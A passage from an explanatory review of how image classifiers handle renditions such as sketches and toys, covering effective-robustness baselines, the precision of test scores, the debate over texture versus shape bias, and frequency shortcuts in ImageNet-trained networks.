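A line fitted to one family of models may not apply to another. Shi, Gare and colleagues also tested 39 models that, like CLIP, were trained on images with text. Within this family, R² was 0.85 for ImageNet-R and 0.86 for ImageNet-Sketch. Across all 75 models, R² fell to 0.02 and 0.075. The two families form separate lines, and the models trained with text do much better on renditions than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

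One proposed alternative predictor is the severity of a model's mistakes on ImageNet. Calling a cat a dog is a milder mistake than calling it a car, because cats and dogs are closer together in a hierarchy of concepts. Across all 75 models, this measure gave an R² of 0.78 for ImageNet-R and 0.82 for ImageNet-Sketch. Among the 36 ImageNet models alone, it did slightly worse than plain accuracy.

The kind of training data, not the amount, explains the separate lines. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), training on a random part of the same data changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

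Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, show that the choice of in-distribution test can reverse a comparison. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned Flickr pictures, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when that test was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to have lower accuracy on an in-distribution test that doesn't match its training data. The line then predicts lower accuracy on the shifted test, and the model looks robust when it exceeds that prediction.

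Their remedy is to predict accuracy from two in-distribution tests at once, x and y, so that the line becomes a plane:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

For models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture of the two, this raised R² from 0.22 to 0.98 on ImageNet-R and from 0.28 to 0.94 on ImageNet-Sketch. The average effective robustness of the LAION models on ImageNet-R fell from 9.5 points to −0.7. Shi, Carlini and colleagues conclude that CLIP-like models are not especially robust once the comparison accounts for their training data. The plane was less accurate for larger LAION models that they had downloaded and not used in the fit. These models still scored 7.5 points above it on ImageNet-R.

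LAION contains many renditions, so a test set drawn from it probably contains some too. If so, accuracy on that test set already partly measures how well a model handles renditions, and the plane explains the LAION models' advantage without showing that they are no better at handling renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP models trained only on LAION's natural images were much closer to the ImageNet line on both rendition sets than CLIP models trained on its renditions. A figure for effective robustness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which baseline models and in-distribution test were used to calculate it.

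### How precise are the scores?

Even a well-chosen measure has sampling error, because a test set is a sample of possible images. For an accuracy p on n independent images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). ResNet-50's 36.1% accuracy on 30,000 renditions has a standard error of 0.28 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5 points. Its 92% accuracy on the 10,000 photographs of ImageNet-200 has an interval about as wide. The interval for the gap between the two accuracies is about ±0.8 points.

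Two models can be compared a little more precisely when they are tested on the same renditions, since only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagreed in this way on 20% of the images, the confidence interval for a small difference would be about half a percentage point either way, compared with nearly 0.8 points for two separate samples.

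The true uncertainty is larger because the images are not independent. A model that fails on one cartoon whippet will probably fail on others. Suppose a model's accuracy varies from class to class with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the 200 classes are a random sample of all the classes of interest, the average is uncertain by 2.8 points either way, no matter how many images each class has. The same reasoning applies to styles, and ImageNet-R has far fewer styles than classes.

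Out-of-distribution accuracy also varied much more between models when Miller and colleagues created groups of similar test images from a small number of originals. The flipped and rotated drawings in ImageNet-Sketch are near-copies of this kind.

Published error bars seldom cover all this. Taori and colleagues draw 99.5% intervals around each model's accuracy, but their method also treats the images as independent. They also repeatedly resample the baseline models to show how much their fitted line depends on the particular models chosen. Neither calculation shows how much a score would change if the same network were retrained from a different random start. If two training methods are each run once and their scores differ by a point on ImageNet-R, it is hard to tell which method is better.

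### Averaging several test sets

Researchers often test a model on several variants of ImageNet and report the average as a robustness score. This average can hide differences in performance across the variants, as the results of Shi, Gare and colleagues for ResNet-50 and ViT-L show.

| Model | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
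| ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 43.2% | 10.3% | 36.5% | 25.5% | 36.7% |
| ViT-L | 63.9% | 28.7% | 10.6% | 42.2% | 28.4% | 34.8% |

ResNet-50 has the higher average, but ViT-L is better on both rendition sets, by 5.7 and 2.9 points. ResNet-50's lead comes mostly from ObjectNet, which consists of photographs.

Averaging effective robustness causes the same problem. Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment with AugMix gave a ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R but essentially none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, which both contain photographs. The average of about three points would wrongly suggest a small general improvement. Across all the models they tested, effective robustness on ImageNet-R correlated only weakly with robustness to image corruptions (0.35) and adversarial attacks (0.30).

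The test sets on which scores vary most also have the most influence on an average. Taori and colleagues found that, for models better than ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. That gain alone raises an average of five sets by at least 1.6 points, even if the model is no better at recognizing renditions.

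## Do image classifiers rely on texture?

When a picture has the texture of one class and the shape of another, standard networks trained on ImageNet usually classify it by texture, whereas people nearly always classify it by shape. Later experiments suggest that the networks also depend heavily on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and much less on how the parts fit together. Researchers still disagree about whether texture or local shape matters more, partly because they define the two differently.

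### The cue-conflict experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018). CNNs are convolutional neural networks, such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which apply small filters across an image and combine the results layer by layer. Many researchers believed that these networks assemble edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. Others thought the networks mostly recognise surface patterns.

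The team tested networks on black silhouettes of objects and on line images that software had traced from photographs. The networks did much worse than people, especially on the line images. But they had never seen such pictures in training, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar and not because the texture was missing. Rendition test sets have the same problem. The researchers therefore wanted images that still looked fairly natural but in which shape and texture disagreed. They made them as follows:

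1. They chose 16 broad categories. Five were animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five were vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck), and six were other manufactured objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven).
2. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture images. An animal's texture image was usually a close-up of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, they used pictures of many copies together, such as rows of bottles.
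3. They kept only pictures that all four of the networks they were testing classified correctly.
4. They merged object photographs with texture images by style transfer. This method uses a trained network to describe an image's content (which features appear where) and its style (which features tend to occur together, regardless of position). It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the content matches the object photograph and the style matches the texture image.
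5. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these both cues came from the same category, so the analysis left them out.

Ten people viewed the images in a laboratory. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. The viewers then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions. The researchers converted the networks' answers from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories.

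The main result is the shape bias. If n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and n_texture the number that match the texture, then:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Answers that match neither cue do not count.

| Viewer | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
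| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference in networks much deeper, wider or more compact than these four, and in one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

The preference is not built into the networks either. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted by style transfer, had a shape bias of 81%. The researchers concluded that ordinary networks learn to rely on texture because doing so works well on ImageNet. They cite BagNets, which can use only small patches of an image and not the relations between them. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, in images of 224 by 224, reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on the stylized images. So a classifier can do fairly well on ImageNet with local detail alone,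 which makes local detail a plausible shortcut.

### How training changes the bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied which parts of training cause the preference for texture. They first checked whether texture is easier for convolutional networks to learn than shape. One of their tests used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from many small S's. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small one. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data to do so.

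The way training images are cropped affects how much a network relies on texture. To add variety, developers usually train ImageNet networks on a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of the image. Such a crop often cuts off a dog's outline but still contains plenty of fur. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in the other three networks they tested.

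Altering the colours, blurring the photographs and adding noise also raised the shape bias. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
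| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations to more of the images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network gave more than three times as many shape answers as the standard one, so the higher ratio reflects a gain in recognising shape as well as a loss in recognising texture. It also did better on ImageNet-Sketch, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 5.5 points lower.

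The training objective had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues compared several networks that had been trained on tasks that need no labels and then had their final layers retrained on ImageNet's labels. A ResNet-50 first trained to tell which way up a photograph was had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels throughout. SimCLR, which learns to match differently altered copies of the same photograph, reached 37.0%. But its alterations include colour distortion and blur, and a network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%. The alterations therefore seem to explain SimCLR's advantage better than its objective does.

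Changing the architecture made little difference. A ResNet-50 that used self-attention instead of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Texture-biased networks also hold a good deal of information about shape that their answers do not show, so a low shape bias indicates little about what their earlier layers detect. Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted simple classifiers to their internal responses to cue-conflict images. Using responses from the end of ResNet-50's convolutional layers, these classifiers identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet, they identified shape more often than texture, at 77.9% against 65.6%. The information about shape declined in the final layers. This fits Singer and colleagues' finding that VGG-16 could recognise line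 drawings after they retrained only its later layers.

### Problems with the cue-conflict test

The cue-conflict test measures preference, or which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. It does not measure reliance, which is how much accuracy the network would lose if a cue were missing. In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline and fur appear together, and a network that prefers the fur might still classify the cat well without it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) base their criticism on this distinction in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

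A model's preference for shape or texture can also depend on how a question is worded. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that asking models that answer questions about images to identify the "texture" instead of the "shape" changed their measured shape bias with no significant effect on accuracy, though wording alone did not fundamentally change which cue they relied on.

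Burgert and colleagues also found three faults in the original experiment:

- The texture images contain colour and pieces of shape. One cue-conflict image combines a boat with a "chair texture" in which parts of chairs remain visible.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture cue covers more of the picture than the shape cue.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

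The original study offers some evidence on the last two points. In one control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, as expected if background texture had inflated the earlier result. In another, people told to ignore the shapes and choose the texture category still leaned substantially towards shape. A set of icons seems unlikely to outweigh an explicit instruction.

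Those viewers may also have chosen shape because they could not make out the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of cue-conflict images. They got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Agreement between viewers, measured with Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

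This weakens the contrast between people and networks. A person who can't tell that a pattern came from a picture of ovens will not answer "oven", even if they prefer texture to shape. People recognised almost all the original texture images, so style transfer must have made many of them hard to recognise. The 95.9% figure therefore reflects both a preference for shape and the poor quality of the transferred textures.

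Shape bias also doesn't measure how often a model recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, for a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. A model that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, though it recognises each cue ten times as often. The ratio can also rise when a model gets worse at recognising texture but no better at recognising shape.

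They also object that the usual scoring considers only a few candidate classes. If a model ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, leaving out "rabbit" makes it appear to have recognised a cat. The restriction has little effect on ResNet-50's shape bias, which is 22% with the restricted list and 18% to 19% with all the classes. But it hides how often networks recognise neither cue. When all classes were available, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks identified the shape in just 4% of cue-conflict images on average, and the texture in 21%.

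### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by altering photographs so that one cue became weaker, then recording how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 broad categories, in the original version and four altered ones:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a grid of 3 by 3 squares and shuffled them. A square might still contain a dog's whole head, but the head would no longer be next to the neck.
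- To disrupt local shape, they shuffled a grid of 6 by 6 squares, each about 37 pixels wide. This breaks up many of the parts themselves.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to shades of grey.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, so four people judged each version. The timing followed the original cue-conflict experiment, but participants chose from a list of category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

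| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT, a transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

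The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 83% when global shape was disrupted, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. People also did worst on this last test, the 6-by-6 shuffle, though they kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and mainly rely on local shape. The second ResNet-50 coped better with the shuffled squares, which suggests that this reliance also depends on training. However, its training included covering parts of photographs and pasting in pieces of others, so it may have done better partly because it was trained on similar damage.

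The experiment doesn't establish that local shape matters more than texture, because the alterations were not equally severe. By the researchers' measurements, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. If removing half of the texture reduces accuracy by a fifth, removing all of it could lower accuracy much more.

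Shuffling also adds false edges where the squares meet. To estimate their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the borders of shuffled squares onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy on these photographs and 7% on shuffled ones. The borders alone therefore caused about half as much loss as shuffling did, although they also interrupt some real outlines.

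The results also depend on the choice of photographs. Most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently in each category, and these probably contain several strong cues, so losing one does less harm. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Local shape still mattered more than texture, both on average and in 88% of individual classes, but the loss from weakened texture was nearly twice as large as in the main experiment. Part of this increase may come from the finer distinctions among 1,000 classes, since telling two dog breeds apart often depends on the coat.

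Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the comparison fairer by matching the damage. They described each photograph by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at different scales and positions. They then calculated how well these measurements separated the 16 categories:

J = spread between categories / spread within categories

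damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

They weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by warping the image. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which reverses the earlier ranking.

Matching the damage may not explain the reversal. Even at the example settings that Jiang and colleagues chose before matching, four of the five networks did worse on blurred images than on warped ones. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with warping. A smooth warp keeps neighbouring parts together, so it probably harms local shape less than shuffling does. Gaussian blur softens outlines more than a bilateral filter does. The new study's shape test was therefore gentler, while its texture test was harsher and also damaged shape. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the alterations,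 networks and measurements they used.

The two sides also use "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles is a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues define it as repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and count the outline of a part as local shape. A network that labels an image "bottle" whenever it detects enough bottle necks, wherever they are, would classify a cue-conflict image by its "texture". It would also fail when shuffling cut the necks apart. Both experimental results could therefore come from the same behaviour.

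### Testing shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, in which each image contains only one cue. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. For the shape images, software isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew its contours in white on black. For the texture images, it cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. They used 6,000 source pictures, 300 for each class.

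These cues are much easier to recognise. The 66 people who took this test named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, with agreement of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks averaged 46% on shape and 63% on texture, compared with 4% and 21% on cue-conflict images.

The test reports a separate score, called sensitivity, for each cue. If the correct class is in position r in the model's full ranking of classes, the image scores 1/r, and the sensitivity is the average over all N images:

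sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ (1/r)

A correct first choice scores 1, a correct second choice scores 0.5, and a correct class in hundredth place scores 0.01.

ResNet-50 scored almost the same for shape (0.56) as for texture (0.57), although its shape bias on cue-conflict images was 22%. The test does detect strong reliance on texture where one would expect it, since the BagNet limited to 9-by-9 patches scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture.

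Separate scores for shape and texture also show that the ratio can be misleading. AlexNet has a higher shape bias than ResNet-50 on cue-conflict images, but its sensitivity to shape is only 0.36. The ratio is even more misleading for a ResNet-50 trained with strong adversarial changes to its images. Its shape bias on cue-conflict images is 74%, more than three times that of the ordinary ResNet-50, but its sensitivity to shape is lower, at 0.43. Its sensitivity to texture is also lower, at 0.50.

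ResNet-50's near balance doesn't prove that it uses the two cues equally in photographs. The shape and texture scores come from different classes, so choosing easier shapes or harder textures could shift the balance. When Kim and colleagues used classes without such distinctive cues, the expected effects of shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant. White contours on black also differ from the photographs the network was trained on, so the shape score may still underestimate how well the network uses shape in ordinary images.

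### Recognising the arrangement of parts

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise how an object's parts fit together, as well as the parts themselves. It uses sets of 16 square pieces, made with an image generator, that form one animal or object in one order and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model scores only if it names both pictures correctly from nine categories, which random guessing would achieve about 1% of the time.

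ResNet-50 succeeded on 17% of the pairs. A ViT trained on ImageNet labels succeeded on 24%, while SigLIP, which uses a transformer of the same size but was trained to match images with text, reached 78%. The ViT and SigLIP have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, so a model can evidently classify photographs well without relying much on the overall arrangement. This agrees with the experiment in which the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle.

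Adversarial training and training on stylised images both raised the shape bias considerably, but Doshi and colleagues found little or no improvement on the anagrams. A network can therefore rely less on texture without getting better at recognising whole objects. It might, for example, use larger or more robust fragments of outline instead.

The anagrams are also an imperfect test of ImageNet models, because they are renditions themselves. The researchers asked the generator for paintings with a black paint texture on a grey background. Some of SigLIP's lead may come from the many paintings in its web training data. But unfamiliar style can't easily explain the whole result, since training on images repainted in the styles of paintings did not help much.

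Newer models may depend less on texture in general. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether the internal responses of recent transformers can be used to separate objects from their background. For several of the models, replacing the textures with random ones made no difference. But separating an object from its background is easier than naming it.

### What this means for renditions

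Two findings have held up well. Standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to follow texture (including small repeated parts) when it conflicts with overall shape. They also rely less than people do on how the parts fit together. It is less certain that they need fine surface texture more than local shape to recognise an ordinary photograph, because the results depend on how researchers weaken each cue.

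Renditions usually alter texture, local shape and colour. A sketch may reduce an eye to a dot, and a plush dog has buttons for eyes, so renditions change the local shapes that the standard ResNet-50 seemed to depend on most. A network that did not use texture at all could therefore still lose accuracy on ImageNet-R.

The size of the accuracy loss also does not show whether classifiers rely on texture. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R is about 39% of its accuracy on photographs of the same classes. With the bilateral filter, a ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy across all ImageNet classes. The difference might come from texture that the filter left behind, distorted parts, missing colour or the unfamiliar look of the image, and an overall accuracy score cannot separate these causes.

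The network's wrong answers may be more informative. A knitted toy dog resembles a cue-conflict image, because the wool could suggest another ImageNet class, such as "mitten". If the network labels the toy a mitten, that is fairly direct evidence that it followed the texture. A pencil sketch of a dog on blank paper is closer to an image with the texture removed, because the paper doesn't suggest any particular animal. If the network labels the sketch a wolf, it may have used the shape and still chosen the wrong class.

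## Do classifiers that depend on shortcuts do worse on renditions?

There is weak evidence that classifiers that depend on shortcuts do worse on renditions. Classifiers did worse on classes with shortcuts than on other classes in ImageNet-R, but not in ImageNet-Sketch. A model's shape bias barely predicts its accuracy on renditions unless the models being compared are about equally accurate on photographs. Neither result shows that shortcuts cause the errors.

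To test whether shortcuts lower scores on renditions, researchers need to measure shortcut use from photographs alone, because inferring it from low rendition scores would be circular. They can then check whether the classes or models that rank high on that measure also do badly on renditions.

### Spatial frequency

The class-by-class measure relies on spatial frequency. A digital image is a grid of brightness values, and adding up simple wave patterns can reproduce any such grid exactly. Each pattern is a set of evenly spaced light and dark stripes that fade into each other, with its own direction, spacing, strength and position. Its spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry broad changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, while high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur.

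The Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern an image contains. For an image x with H rows and W columns:

F(u, v) = Σ x(h, w) · e^(−2πi(uh/H + vw/W))

The sum runs over all pixels (h, w), and u and v are the numbers of cycles down and across the image. Each F(u, v) is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the pattern, and its angle gives the position of the stripes. A colour channel of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of these values, which together make up its Fourier spectrum.

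To filter an image, researchers multiply the spectrum by a mask M, which is 1 for the frequencies they want to keep and 0 for the rest, and then reverse the transform:

filtered image = F⁻¹(M · F(x))

A regular texture survives well under a mask that keeps only a few of an image's frequencies. If a mesh has a wire every 8 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, most of its energy lies at 28 cycles across the image and at multiples of 28, so a mask that keeps those frequencies keeps the mesh. A sharp outline is made of waves at many frequencies, so it blurs or breaks up when most of them are missing. But a sparse mask can also preserve a rough silhouette or a patch of colour, so it does not cleanly separate texture from shape.

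### Searching for frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a model to recognise a class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for such sets by removing one frequency at a time. (This is not the Wang who created ImageNet-Sketch.) They recorded how much each removal raised the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. For each class, they kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most.

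That method needs a separate test for every frequency and every class, so the team used it on only ten ImageNet classes. It can also miss frequencies that are useful only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, replaced it with a hierarchical search that is fast enough for all of ImageNet. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Sample patches of the Fourier spectrum, each covering a group of neighbouring frequencies, and filter the images so that only the sampled patches remain.
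2. Run the model on the filtered images and keep the patches that give the lowest loss for the class.
3. Repeat the search within those patches, more finely each time. After six stages about 5% of the frequencies are left, or roughly 2,500 of the 50,176.
4. Test the model on images of the class that contain only those frequencies. If it still recognises more than a chosen share of them, count the class as a shortcut class.

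For example, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, recognised 66% of the full images of window screens but 94% of the filtered ones, which had lost about 95% of their frequencies. A photograph of a window screen usually shows other things too, such as a frame or a garden behind the mesh, and the filter probably removed much of the detail that had suggested other classes.

The 94% may also be due to the filtering itself, since an image made from a few strong frequencies tends to look like a grid whatever it originally showed. The network might therefore have labeled filtered images of many other classes "window screen" too. The 2025 study does not report how often that happened.

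The 2023 study reports such false positives, some at very high rates. A ResNet-18 trained with stylised images recognised 98% of Siamese cats from their 5% of frequencies, but it also labelled 55% of the images of other classes "Siamese cat" when they went through the same filter. Wang and colleagues treat this combination as the mark of a shortcut because it shows that the frequencies push the network towards one answer regardless of the object. Without the false positives, a high score on filtered images could also mean that the filter kept enough information to identify the object properly.

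The search also shows only that a few frequencies are sufficient. A network might recognise a strawberry equally well from its seeds alone or from its outline without the seeds. Measuring dependence would require removing the shortcut frequencies from full photographs and seeing how much accuracy fell.

Some of these rules are sensible, since a window screen, for example, is a mesh. A frequency shortcut also need not be a texture shortcut. The Siamese cat shortcut was based on shape, and it appeared in a network trained on images with altered textures.

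### Shortcut classes on five test sets

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio compared the accuracy of shortcut classes with that of the other classes for four models trained on ImageNet. The general pattern was the same in all four:

| Test set | Kind of image | Accuracy of shortcut classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs | Higher than other classes |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs | Higher |
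| ImageNet-C | Photographs with noise, blur and similar damage | Higher |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | About the same |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions in many media | Lower |

The first three sets consist of photographs, in which a mesh or a coat of fur keeps most of its pattern, so a classifier can still identify the object by that pattern. ImageNet-C is meant to test robustness to changed conditions, but a classifier could do well on it by using a shortcut that fails on a toy or a cartoon. A good score under one distribution shift is therefore poor evidence that a model uses no shortcuts, especially if the shift leaves texture largely intact.

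Part of the advantage on photographs comes from how the study selected the classes. A class qualifies if the model recognises it from a fraction of the image, which favours classes that are already easy for the model. If the advantage came only from this selection, it might well disappear on sketches. But selection alone probably would not turn it into a disadvantage, so the ImageNet-R result is the more interesting of the two rendition results.

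The results on the two rendition sets may differ because sketches keep more of the relevant patterns. An artist can draw the lines of a mesh or a honeycomb, while a plush toy replaces the original surface with fabric. The choice of classes could also explain the difference. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so every shortcut class affects its result, but only the shortcut classes among ImageNet-R's 200 can affect the result on that set.

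The finding also depends on how strict the search is. With looser filters, which kept about 22% of the frequencies, and a low threshold for counting as a shortcut, the shortcut classes did slightly better than the others on both rendition sets. This doesn't necessarily contradict the stricter search, because a class that a model can recognise from a fifth of the frequencies may just be an easy class, while recognition from a twentieth is more unusual.

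### Are these classes just harder to draw?

The comparison is between classes that differ in much more than whether a model has a shortcut for them. If a class is recognisable mainly by its texture, a model is likely to learn a texture shortcut for it, and artists are likely to have trouble depicting it. Models could then do worse on renditions of shortcut classes even if the shortcuts had no effect.

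Some classes from earlier experiments show how plausible this is. Kim and colleagues included the dishrag among classes that people identify mainly by texture, and a simple drawing of one is little more than a crooked rectangle. Burgert and colleagues found that networks relied unusually little on local shape for classes including corn, guacamole, stone walls, bookstalls, zebras and spiders' webs. A cartoon of guacamole is a green lump in a bowl, but zebras and webs are easy to draw because a few lines are enough to show their patterns.

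People find some classes much harder to recognise in drawings than others. *Freehand Sketch Recognition Using Deep Features* (2015) describes a collection of 20,000 sketches in 250 categories, drawn by members of the public. Many were ambiguous, such as two concentric circles that could be a tyre or a doughnut. When researchers checked the sketches with human viewers, they found only 160 of the categories unambiguous. The pictures in ImageNet-R are better, since workers confirmed that each one showed the named object, although confirming that a picture shows guacamole is much easier than naming it without a hint.

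The small number of classes is another problem. Raising the threshold makes the shortcuts more convincing, but fewer classes qualify, and fewer still are in ImageNet-R. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points across classes, the average of 10 classes is uncertain by about 12 points either way, and the average of 40 classes by about 6. A moderate difference between a small group of strong-shortcut classes and the rest could easily be due to which classes happened to be in the group.

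One way to control for the difficulty of a class is to compare different models on that class. If the shortcut matters, a model that has learned it should do worse on renditions of the class than a model that hasn't. The 2023 study contains the numbers for a small test of this kind, although it does not make the comparison.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on photographs of ten classes and tested them on ImageNet-SCT, a set of 700 renditions in seven styles, including cartoons, sculptures and toys. The test classes were related to the training classes. For example, horses replaced zebras, and the correct answer for a picture of a horse was "zebra". The researchers expected a network with a texture shortcut to fail on horses, because they have the shape of a zebra without its stripes. Fishing vessels replaced container ships, which they resemble more in texture than in shape, so a texture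 shortcut should help.

The results seemed to fit. ResNet-18 got only 3% of the horses right, compared with an average of 37% for all ten classes, and it did better than average on fishing vessels, at 43%. The researchers concluded that shortcuts can both impair generalisation and give a false impression of it. The comparison between networks is less favourable to that conclusion:

| Network | Filtered zebras recognised | Horse renditions labelled "zebra" | Filtered container ships recognised | Fishing-vessel renditions labelled "container ship" |
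|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 3% | 54% | 43% |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 26% | 0% | 18% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 16% | 3% | 88% | 41% |
| ResNet-18 with stylised images | 6% | 0% | 6% | 64% |
| ResNet-50 | 16% | 6% | 70% | 44% |
| VGG-16 | 6% | 3% | 70% | 53% |

AutoAugment, like AugMix, alters the training photographs. VGG-16 and the network trained with stylised images recognised almost no zebras from the selected frequencies, so they had no such shortcut for zebras, but they failed on horses as badly as ResNet-18 did. The network with the weakest shortcut for container ships did best on fishing vessels. It also had the highest overall average, 49%, but even allowing for that, networks with stronger shortcuts did not do better on fishing vessels.

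With 70 images per class, each rendition score is uncertain by up to about 12 points, and six networks are too few to rule out a modest effect. The horses were also a questionable test, because stripes are part of what distinguishes zebras from horses, and a network that does not label a horse "zebra" has not made an obvious mistake. The same study has a better demonstration of the zebra shortcut, a photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes that a network confidently labelled "zebra". But this example does not show how often the shortcut causes errors on renditions.

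### Shape bias across 48 models

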